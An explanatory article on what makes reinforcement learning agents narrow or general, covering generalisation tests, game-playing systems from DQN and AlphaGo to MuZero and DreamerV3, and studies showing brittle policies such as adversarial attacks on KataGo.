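# Narrow and general reinforcement learning: from mastering one game to learning new tasks, and what the shift means for safety

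## What makes a reinforcement learning agent narrow or general?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Researchers developed much of the field using games, which have fixed rules and a score and which a computer can play millions of times. The best-known result came in Seoul in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol four games to one. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that experts had thought play of that strength was at least ten years away. AlphaGo could play only Go, but ten years later, some agents work out the rules of games that nobody has explained to them.

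Reinforcement learning agents are usually called "narrow" if they master one game and "general" if they can learn new tasks. The difference matters for safety because people can test a narrow agent in the one game where it will run, but they can't test a general agent in advance on every task it might learn. "General" has several meanings in this literature, so an agent can be general in one sense and narrow in another.

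### The learning loop

An RL problem consists of an agent and an environment. *Foundations for Reinforcement Learning* (Van Roy, 2024) describes how they interact at each step: the agent carries out an action and the environment returns an observation. A reward comes with the observation. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule that picks its next action from what it has observed. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

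In a very small game, an agent starts on the middle square of a five-square corridor and can step left or right. A treasure lies on the right-hand end square, but the agent observes only the number of the square it stands on. Stepping onto the treasure earns a reward of 1 and ends the game, and every other step earns 0. At first the agent steps at random. Each time it reaches the treasure, the training algorithm raises the probability of the steps that led there, and after enough attempts the policy amounts to "always step right".

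The quantity that training pushes up is the expected discounted return. In the notation of *Of Mice and Machines* (2025), a comparison of mice with RL agents, it is

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], with the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, …

At step t, the game is in state sₜ, the policy picks action aₜ, and r is the reward for taking that action in that state. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards worth less. E is the average over any randomness in the game and the policy. With γ = 0.9, "always step right" earns 0 on its first step and 1 on its second, so its return is 0.9. A policy that flips a coin at every step also finds the treasure eventually, but it wanders, so its expected return is only about 0.47. Discounting is also useful in tasks that never end, where an undiscounted sum could be infinite (*Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). With γ = 0.9, a reward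 of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10.

Large games work the same way. AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, learned from a single number at the end of each game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

### Held-out tasks, zero-shot tests and transfer

The formula covers only one task. If the treasure moves to the left end of the corridor, "always step right" never earns anything. The same problem arises in real research. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) criticize much RL research for testing policies in exactly the environment where they trained, and say that the resulting policies do badly when that environment changes even slightly.

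The remedy is to train the agent on some tasks from a family and keep the rest, the held-out tasks, for testing only. Kirk and colleagues describe each task by its "context", which fixes everything about the task except the list of possible actions. In the corridor, the context is which side the treasure is on. In Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games whose levels a program generates, the context is the number the program uses to build a level. The agent trains on 200 levels of a game and is then tested on the full range of levels.

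A test is zero-shot if the agent gets no practice on the held-out task, or, in the wording of *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), no "fine-tuning or adaptation period". Researchers often report the difference between the two scores as well:

generalisation gap = expected return on training tasks − expected return on test tasks

The gap for "always step right" is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9, the worst possible. The coin-flipping policy scores 0.47 whichever side the treasure is on, so its gap is zero even though it plays poorly. Kirk and colleagues make the same point about random policies, so they recommend the test score as the main measure and the gap only as a supplement.

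Transfer is the wider term, covering any change in performance or learning speed on one task that comes from training on others. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that agents already trained on millions of small tasks in a simulated 3D world could adapt to a complex new one with 30 minutes of further training, while agents that started from scratch could not learn such tasks at all. Transfer can also be negative. If the treasure moves to the left end, an untrained agent that picks directions at random would find it sooner than an agent that has learned to step right every time. The trained agent never reaches the left end, so it never receives the reward from which it could learn that the treasure has moved.

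### Four things that people call general

Playing one game well and transferring to another are separate achievements, as Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*. Their survey sorts game-playing agents by what they reuse, and its classification can be simplified to four cases.

A **specialist agent** carries nothing from one task to the next. An agent that always steps right is one, and so is AlphaZero's trained chess network. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game, so the shogi network gained nothing from what the chess network learned.

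A **reusable algorithm** can be applied to new tasks, but it has to train a new policy for each one. Running the corridor's training program again with the treasure on the left produces the policy "always step left". This is the sense of "General" in the title of Silver and colleagues' paper, which used the same algorithm for all three games with almost no adjustment. AlphaZero therefore counts as both general and narrow, because its general algorithm produces specialized agents. DreamerV3, the subject of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), is a purer example because it uses one configuration for more than 150 tasks and trains a policy from scratch for each. This mostly benefits engineers, who no longer have to retune the method for every new problem.

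A **multi-task policy** uses one set of weights for several tasks. Suppose the corridor has a sign on the wall, red when the treasure is on the right and blue when it is on the left, and the agent trains on both versions. One network can then learn to go right when the sign is red and left when it is blue. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, which handles 604 tasks with a single set of weights, although it learned them by imitating recorded behaviour, much of it from specialist RL agents, rather than by its own trial and error. Sharing weights across familiar tasks does not show that a policy can handle an unfamiliar one. The corridor agent, for example, has not learned which way to go when the sign is green.

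An **adaptive agent** carries over an ability to learn. Suppose the sign is removed and the agent, now with a memory of its earlier steps, is trained on many corridors, with the treasure on the left in half of them and on the right in the rest. The best policy is now to walk to one end and turn round if nothing is there. When the treasure is on the left, an agent that tries the right end first reaches it on the sixth step, for a return of about 0.59. On a second attempt at the same corridor, with its memory intact, it goes straight to the left and earns 0.9. Only the contents of its memory have changed, not its weights. In Kirk and colleagues' strict sense, 0.59 is the zero-shot score, and the improvement to 0.9 is not zero-shot because it uses experience from the test task.

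*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes AdA, an agent that improves at held-out tasks in a 3D world within minutes while its weights stay fixed. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that OpenAI trained with both text prediction and RL, is another example. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it plays unfamiliar games without instructions and keeps notes on the rules as it discovers them. It is also a multi-task policy, since the same model writes software and browses the web.

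Two people can each call their system general while making almost unrelated claims, because the word can describe either a training method or a single trained policy. If a method succeeds in 150 separate training runs, each on a different task, that is evidence about the method, but not about whether any one of the 150 resulting policies could perform another's task.

### Is a chess program general?

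Chess programs are hard to classify under this scheme. A good one can play from any legal position, and there are about 10⁴⁷ of them by Plaat's figure, so it constantly meets positions that never came up in training. AlphaZero's network takes any board position as input. When Silver and colleagues started matches from each of the twelve most popular human openings, AlphaZero convincingly defeated Stockfish, the leading conventional engine of the time. Recall of past games cannot explain these results, so AlphaZero does generalise, and over a far larger space than most "general" agents face.

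A chess program meets new positions, but the pieces, moves and goal stay the same. Kirk and colleagues distinguish new states within one problem, the older concern of RL, from new problems, and by that distinction the chess program is narrow. But the distinction depends partly on how a researcher defines a task. The formalism allows a context to set a task's starting position, so a researcher could define every chess position as a separate task, hold out a million of them and report an excellent zero-shot score without changing the program.

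A change of rules is a better test of generality. Shogi players may put captured pieces back on the board, which chess does not allow, and DeepMind acknowledged that AlphaZero could not take up another game without repeating the RL process from scratch. The chess program is general across positions but narrow across games. Much smaller changes can also break a policy. Luo and colleagues cite experiments in which agents failed when an Atari game switched to a different mode. Anyone who calls an agent general therefore needs to specify what was new to it, whether a position, a level, a map, a mode or a whole game. Even a whole new game may require only familiar skills, such as finding a way through a maze.

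### Breadth, skill and autonomy

An agent's generality is also separate from its performance. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) put the two on separate axes in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks.) Performance, or depth, is how well a system does a given task compared with people. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level of performance. Their examples date from September 2023, and those of general systems are now out of date.

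| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 No AI | – | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk (human workers) |
| 1 Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2 Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none yet |
| 3 Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
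| 4 Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5 Superhuman | better than all people | AlphaZero, Stockfish, AlphaFold | none yet |

A system's rating depends on its minimum performance across most of the tasks considered. A "Competent AGI" has to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, though it may be superhuman at a few. Ranking ChatGPT as it was in 2023 against AlphaZero on a single scale makes little sense, because ChatGPT handled a wide range of tasks with limited skill, while AlphaZero excelled at a few board games.

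The grid fits RL awkwardly because Morris and colleagues rate what a system can do and deliberately ignore how it does it. AlphaZero, which taught itself, shares a cell with Stockfish, whose programmers wrote much of its chess knowledge by hand, and a reusable algorithm has no cell. But their definition of the general column includes "learning new skills", so an adaptive agent meets a part of the definition that a fixed multi-task policy does not.

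The more serious complaint is that the grid's two columns, narrow and general, are too crude. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) attributes this objection to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who replace the columns with five degrees of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). The objection is reasonable for game-playing agents, because one board game, Gato's 604 tasks and the more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks in AdA's simulated world could all count as a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", the grid's definition of narrow. Morris and colleagues also leave open which tasks should count and how many of them a system must master. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) addresses the first question with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

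Autonomy is a third property, which Morris and colleagues grade on a separate scale, from a person doing everything to a system acting without supervision. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that autonomy is not required for a place in the grid. A car that drives itself everywhere would be highly autonomous, but Morris and colleagues would still class it as narrow. A language model that summarises documents on request is broad but has hardly any autonomy. Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but people choose how much to grant.

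### What counts as new

A treasure on the left is new only to an agent that never trained with treasures there. AdA never trained on its held-out tasks, but they are new in a limited sense, because they come from the same simulated world as its training tasks and have the same sort of objects and rules. Some overlap of this kind is unavoidable. Kirk and colleagues doubt that anyone can improve generalisation for all kinds of tasks at once, because what helps in one family of tasks may hurt in another. The habit of trying the right end of the corridor first, for example, becomes harmful if that end contains a trap.

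*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of unfamiliar games and a practical test of their novelty. Every game had to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. The designers checked whether one program could solve two of the games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too alike. This check compares the games with each other, but not with a model's training data. While testing Google's Gemini 3 on the older ARC puzzles, which are grids of numbers that stand for colours, the foundation noticed that the model's reasoning used the right colour for each number, although the prompt gave neither the colour code nor the name of the benchmark. The foundation took this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model. It also described how a developer could generate millions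 of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions, so that even an unpublished puzzle would contain little that was new to the model. The same game can therefore be new to one agent and familiar to another, depending on what each trained on.

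## How did agents master single games, and what did not carry over?

Programs were teaching themselves games before deep learning. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon by playing against itself. A small neural network estimated the chance of winning from each position, and after every move, training moved the previous position's estimate towards the new one's. TD-Gammon came close to the best human players, but its method did not spread far. As Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues write in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), RL had worked only where people could design useful inputs by hand, or where the state of the task was simple and fully visible.

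### Atari from the screen

Their own program, the deep Q-network or DQN, learned games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, from the picture and the score. It doesn't learn a policy directly. It learns a number Q(s, a) for each action a in state s: the discounted return the agent can expect if it takes that action and plays as well as possible afterwards. The policy is then to take the action with the highest Q. The rule for learning these numbers, Q-learning, is

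Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves.

In the earlier example of the five-square corridor, with the squares numbered from the left, the agent is on square 3 and the treasure is on square 5. The agent's current estimate for stepping right from square 3 is 0.2, and its estimates on square 4 are 0.8 for right and 0.3 for left. It steps right and receives no reward. With γ = 0.9 the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and with α = 0.5 the estimate moves halfway there, from 0.2 to 0.46. After many such steps it settles at 0.9, the true return of always stepping right. The treasure raises the estimate on square 3 through the estimate on square 4, although the step from square 3 never earns a reward itself.

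An Atari game has too many possible screens for a table of Q values, so DQN uses a neural network to estimate them. The input is the last four frames, shrunk and converted to greyscale, and the output is one Q value for each joystick action. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the target and the estimate.

A naive version of this tends to go wrong. Consecutive frames look alike, and the agent's current behaviour determines what it sees next. For example, an agent that favours moving left will train mostly on the left side of the screen. Mnih and colleagues therefore stored the most recent million frames in a "replay memory" and trained on random samples from it. They also computed the targets with an older copy of the network, which they updated only occasionally, because otherwise each update to the network would also change the targets it was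 being trained to match.

DQN was tested on 49 games. Its settings were tuned informally on five of them and then left unchanged, so the other 44 tested whether the method worked on games it hadn't been tuned for. But each game needed a separate network, trained on about 38 days' worth of play. On a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%, DQN scored above 75% on 29 of the games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, it learned to dig a tunnel at the side so that the ball destroyed the wall from behind. It made almost no progress in Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long-range planning and which only later agents, such as Agent57, learned to play well.

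### Self-play and tree search

Go was harder than chess. A position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, which used neural networks to choose which moves to examine and to judge positions without playing them out.

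A policy network first learned to imitate human experts, training on 30 million positions and predicting 57% of the experts' moves correctly. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and RL made moves from won games more likely and those from lost games less likely. The new version beat the original in more than 80% of games. Finally, a value network learned to predict the winner from a position. At first it memorised the results of whole games, and its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on but 0.37 on others. Silver and colleagues fixed this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234.

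Before each move, AlphaGo runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats four steps many times:

1. **Selection.** From the current position, the program follows the moves with the highest Q + u. Here Q is a move's average result so far, and u is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it.
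2. **Expansion.** When it reaches a position that is new to the tree, the policy network supplies probabilities for the moves from there.
3. **Evaluation.** The program averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast, rough playout to the end of the game.
4. **Backup.** It adds this evaluation to the running average of every move on the path.

AlphaGo's search chooses which move to examine next by adding a bonus to each move's average value. The bonus is proportional to the move's prior probability divided by one plus its number of visits, so it shrinks with each visit and stops the search from settling on one move too early. If the constant of proportionality is 1, a move with an average of 0.50, a probability of 0.6 and nine visits scores 0.50 + 0.06 = 0.56. A rival with an average of 0.45, a probability of 0.3 and one visit scores 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60, so the search examines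 the rival next. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it visited most often. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil before it played Lee Sedol.

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no human games. Its search finds better moves than its network would choose alone, so training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and to predict who wins. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. The program reached superhuman strength in about five million games of self-play, according to the summary of *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. It beat the original AlphaGo 100–0 after three days of training, as Axios reported in *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

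AlphaZero used the same training loop for chess, shogi and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reports superhuman play in all three within 24 hours, starting with only the rules. MuZero later learned without being given the rules. The trained networks did not carry over between games, which is unsurprising since shogi has 81 squares and Go has 361 points, and a shogi network's outputs represent shogi moves.

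### StarCraft and Dota

In 2019 large-scale self-play reached video games in which both sides act at once and see only part of the map. The programs that played them did not use tree search. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned StarCraft II, a war game, first by imitating human replays and then by RL in a league of agents, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the others. After 44 days in the league it ranked above 99.8% of active human players. DeepMind limited how fast it could act and made it view the map through a camera, as people do. StarCraft II has three playable races, and DeepMind trained a separate agent for each. An earlier version had beaten two professionals 5-0, but it could play only one race, on one map.

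OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a battle game for teams of five. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 and won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against people in a public event called OpenAI Arena. Over ten months of training, it had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota. The game was substantially restricted, though. Players could choose from only 17 of its 117 heroes, and OpenAI barred some items that let a player control several units at once.

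The Dota project did involve one kind of transfer. The publisher kept changing the game and the team kept changing the network, so the team developed "surgery", a way of carrying trained weights over to the new version. This saved them from restarting training after every change, but it required engineers and further training each time, so it provides little evidence of how well a finished policy would handle a change by itself.

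### Small changes to a familiar game

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) tested this in Breakout in *Schema Networks*. They trained A3C, a leading deep RL method of the time, on the standard game, then tested it on altered layouts without further practice. They compared it with their own program, the Schema Network, which learns rules of cause and effect about objects (for example, that a brick disappears when the ball hits it) and uses them to plan. When they moved the paddle up by a few pixels, A3C, using only the screen image, averaged 0.6 points per game, while the Schema Network averaged 41.4. With a wall in the middle of the screen, A3C averaged 9.6 and the Schema Network 35.2.

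These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. A3C trained on only 200,000 frames, compared with DQN's 50 million per game, and Kansky and colleagues did not measure its score on ordinary Breakout, so we cannot tell how much skill it lost and how much it never had. The Schema Network also received a ready-made list of objects. Giving A3C information about the objects raised its score with the moved paddle to 11.1 but did not help with the wall.

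Another of the Schema Network experiments was fairer, because both programs trained until they stopped improving. Bricks of some colours added a point and others subtracted one. The colours were mixed during training, but in the test all the bricks that subtracted a point were on one side. The Schema Network averaged 5.8 points, and A3C, which was given object information, averaged 1.6. That gap is smaller than the spread of either program's scores. The result agrees with the other experiments but is much less dramatic.

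Eight years later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) provided better evidence. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues built HackAtari, a set of more than 200 variations on Atari games, by editing the console's memory while a game runs. Most of the variations make the game easier for a person, or at least no harder. This matters because an agent might fail at a harder variation only because of the added difficulty. Most of the agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games, and the researchers recorded their scores before and after each change. The table shows some of these scores for DQN and two other widely used methods, PPO and IMPALA.

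| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball flies towards the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing: agent's fighter turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Breakout: all bricks turn red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
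| Star Gunner: flying enemies stay still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

Pong is the clearest case. In the normal game, the computer opponent moves its paddle with the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. The agents had learned to rely on this cue. When the opponent stopped moving, DQN went from winning almost every point to losing most of them, even though the game had become easier. Blüml and colleagues add that the usual method for showing which parts of the screen matter to a network would not have exposed this. It highlights the ball and both paddles, so an observer would conclude that the agent was playing sensibly.

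About 130 people tried 15 of the games, one game each. After 10 to 15 minutes of practice, they played the original and then a variation. They scored higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the deep RL agents, lost more than half its score in ten.

The comparison with humans is a little unfair to the agents. A person who sits down at Boxing already knows that a fighter who changes colour is still the same fighter, whereas the agent has only ever experienced one version of one game. In Kangaroo, the agents earned points by punching monkeys and neglected the rescue that the game is nominally about, so a version without monkeys removed their source of points. The last two rows of the table also show that some changes did no harm or even helped. But the losses are too large and too common for these points to explain them all, and the Pong result does not depend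 on the human comparison.

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive objects instead of pixels. Changes of colour hardly affected these agents, but most changes to how a game plays still hurt them badly. The best agent, which uses decision trees, lost about 20% of its performance overall. Like the Breakout results, this shows that information about objects helps but does not by itself make an agent understand the game.

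### How many levels are enough?

Training on many versions of a game might produce a less brittle policy than training on one. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) measured how many versions, or levels, this takes in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the 16 Procgen games. For each game, they trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, always for 200 million steps, and tested them on unseen levels. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did well in training but much worse in the test. Closing this gap took as many as 10,000 levels.

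Ten thousand levels is a lot for games whose rules never change. A person who has played a few levels of a platform game can usually manage the next. Still, the result is encouraging, because the same algorithm that memorises 100 levels learns something general from 10,000. In many of the games, scores on the training levels also rose once the set was large enough, which suggests that learning one level helped the agent with others. Larger networks also did better on unseen levels.

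In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues gave agents the levels in a fixed order. An agent had to finish each level to reach the next, and any failure ended the attempt, roughly as in an Atari game. The agents became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. But their performance collapsed when the levels came in random order, and Cobbe and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general. A high score in a game that always starts the same way may therefore come from practicing one route.

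### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak ones

This criticism can apply to board games too. Every game of Go soon reaches a position that nobody has seen before, but self-play visits only the positions that its own style of play produces. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for other positions by training an opponent, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. KataGo was the strongest Go program available to the public, and it learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. The adversary repeatedly played a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies.

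Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. With ten million steps per move, which can take over an hour, KataGo still lost 72% of the time. Yet the adversary is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and drops only when it is too late to save the ring, often one move before the capture.

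One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional could expect to beat anyone. Other people have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way, which shows that the weakness was widespread. The adversary itself did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

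KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. This stopped the original adversary, but after some further training the adversary won 47% of its games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds in which it learned to resist the current adversary and the adversary then learned to get round the defence. The final version beat all but the last of these adversaries. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, still won 81% of its games when KataGo ran 512 search steps per move. Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, but it lost to the ring trick too.

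These programs do more than memorise. KataGo generalises very well to the positions that arise in normal strong play. It had been in public use for years, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before a purpose-built opponent found it. KataGo lacks a reliable concept of a ring of stones and of when the ring is in danger, which Tseng and colleagues say amateurs learn easily. The Go result is in some ways more troubling than the Atari ones, because the rules and board had not changed and KataGo's superhuman skill at the very task it trained for had given no sign of the gap.

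### Why one game gives so little to carry over

Training compares policies only by the return they earn in the training game, so the reward does not distinguish between two policies that earn the same return there, however differently they would behave elsewhere. In ordinary Pong, an agent can win by tracking either the ball or the opponent's paddle. Even if the designer wants it to track the ball, the reward does not specify this. Which policy the agent learns depends on which is easier for the network, and tracking the paddle is evidently easy.

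Procgen shows how variety changes this. An agent trained on 100 levels can score by memorising each one. With 10,000, a rule that works on all of them is easier to learn, and a policy without one loses points in training, where the algorithm can correct it. Variety only helps with the features that vary, though. If the opponent's paddle followed the ball in a thousand different Pong courts, an agent could still learn to track the paddle instead of the ball.

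Self-play supplies variety because the opponent improves along with the agent, but both players share the same weaknesses. If neither version of KataGo evaluates rings correctly, neither will deliberately attack one, so misjudging a ring rarely loses a game and training does little to correct the error. Tseng and colleagues consider this the likely explanation now that a different type of network has failed in the same way, though they have not shown it directly. AlphaStar's league used specialist opponents to try to address the same problem.

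A policy trained on one game can still transfer. IMPALA's average score stayed above the human level across the HackAtari variations, and its Pong score barely fell. An agent may learn a robust strategy because it happens to be the easiest one. But training on a single game doesn't select for robust strategies, and the training score doesn't show whether the agent has learned one.

### Mastery was the aim

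A fair objection to all these tests is that they measure something the agents' designers never promised. AlphaGo's purpose was to win at Go. Mnih and colleagues said they wanted "a single algorithm" that could acquire many skills, and they openly reported that each game had its own network. Blüml and colleagues criticize them using a line from the same paper, which says that agents must "generalize past experience to new situations". But that line describes what RL needs in settings of real-world complexity, and a new screen in a familiar game is arguably a new situation too. The HackAtari results don't undermine what DQN achieved, but they do count against treating a human-level score as proof of human-like understanding.

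The methods carried over well. DQN's settings worked on dozens of games that nobody had tuned them for. AlphaGo Zero's training loop also worked for chess and shogi, and Plaat suggests that the network's structure itself must contain some element of general learning. KataGo used the same method, as did the adversary that beat it. PPO trained both OpenAI Five and the Procgen agents.

Reusing a method on a new game still means repeating the training. DQN trained a separate network from scratch for each of 49 games, which took about five years of play in total. The human tester practiced each game for about two hours.

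## Does training on many games produce a general agent?

After DQN, researchers used games to pursue more general agents in two ways. Some looked for a single algorithm that could learn every game in a large collection. Others trained one network on many games together, hoping that skills from some games would help it learn new ones. The first approach has made a lot of progress, but it cannot by itself produce an agent that plays a game it never trained on. The second could, though results so far are mixed.

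### Planning without the rules

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game, because it has to work out which position each move leads to. Atari games come with no such rulebook. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) got round this in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. Their program, MuZero, learns a substitute for the rules, made of three functions:

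- **Representation**, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ), turns the observations so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
- **Dynamics**, (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- **Prediction**, (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ), gives a probability for each action and an estimate of the return.

The tree search then runs on hidden states instead of real positions. To train the functions, MuZero takes a moment from a recorded game and feeds the next five actions through g. It adjusts all three functions so that the predicted rewards match the real ones, the action probabilities match what the search chose, and the value estimates match the returns. A hidden state does not need enough information to redraw the screen, so it can leave out a cloud that drifts across the background and never affects the score.

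MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% and its mean was 4,999% on the human-normalised scale used for DQN. Search mattered less in Atari than in Go. Atari scores stopped improving at about 100 simulations per move, and the policy network played well with almost no search.

Those averages included some complete failures. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) point out in *Agent57* that MuZero beat the human benchmark on only 51 of the 57 games. The remaining games tend to have either late feedback or rare rewards. In Skiing, the penalty for missing a gate arrives only at the end of the run, so the agent has to connect it with something it did long before. In Montezuma's Revenge, hundreds of actions may pass before the first reward.

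The program Agent57 adds a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Its total reward is rᵉ + βrⁱ, where rᵉ comes from the game, rⁱ is the novelty bonus and β sets how much novelty counts. Agent57 trains 32 policies for each game, each with its own β and its own discount factor γ, which ranges from 0.99 to 0.9999. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004% of its value at 0.99 and about 90% at 0.9999. Before each episode, a simple selection algorithm picks a policy, favouring those that have recently scored well. The agent can therefore explore a lot in one game and very little in another without an engineer choosing the settings.

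Agent57 was the first deep RL agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games, but it needed an enormous amount of practice. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that in Surround, a game in which two players try to trap each other, Agent57 scored −8.6 after one billion frames and 8.8 after 90 billion. At the Atari's 60 frames per second, 90 billion frames is more than 47 years of play. A successor called MEME scored 9.6 in the same game after 200 million frames, or about 38 days.

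### Learning inside a world model

DreamerV3 also learns a model of its environment, but it uses the model for practice and not for search. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, which appeared in *Nature*. Training repeats five steps:

1. The agent plays the real game and stores what it observed, what it did and what reward it received.
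2. A "world model" trains on the stored play. It compresses each observation into a short code and learns to predict the next code from the earlier ones and the chosen action. It also learns to predict the reward and whether the game ends, and to reconstruct the observation from the code.
3. Starting from a stored moment, the policy network (the "actor") chooses an action, and the world model predicts the resulting code and reward. This continues for 16 steps, and the real game is not involved.
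4. A second network, the "critic", estimates the return still to come after the sixteenth step.
5. If an action's simulated return is higher than the critic expected, training makes the action more likely. If it is lower, training makes the action less likely.

When DreamerV3 returns to the real game, it acts straight from the policy network without looking ahead. Its world model also differs from MuZero's in what it learns from. Hafner and colleagues switched off each training signal in turn and found that DreamerV3 depends mostly on reconstructing its observations and less on rewards. This matters for generality because a model that learns mainly by predicting what comes next could in principle learn from video without scores.

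The hardest part was finding one configuration for more than 150 tasks whose rewards differ in size and frequency. In step 5, for example, DreamerV3 scales the difference between the simulated return R and the critic's estimate v:

(R − v) / max(1, S)

Here S is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns. In a game whose returns run from 0 to about 5,000, dividing by S scales them to roughly 0 to 1. If rewards are rare and S is below 1, the formula does not scale the difference, because enlarging it would mostly amplify noise. With such adjustments, DreamerV3 matched or beat methods that experts had tuned for particular kinds of task.

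DreamerV3's best-known result is in Minecraft, where a player has to obtain a series of items, each needed for a later one, before mining a diamond. It was the first algorithm to find diamonds from scratch, without human recordings or a hand-made sequence of lessons. All ten training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 100 days of game time, and each run used one graphics processor for nine days. VPT, an earlier OpenAI system, used 720 processors, also for nine days, and learned partly from human play.

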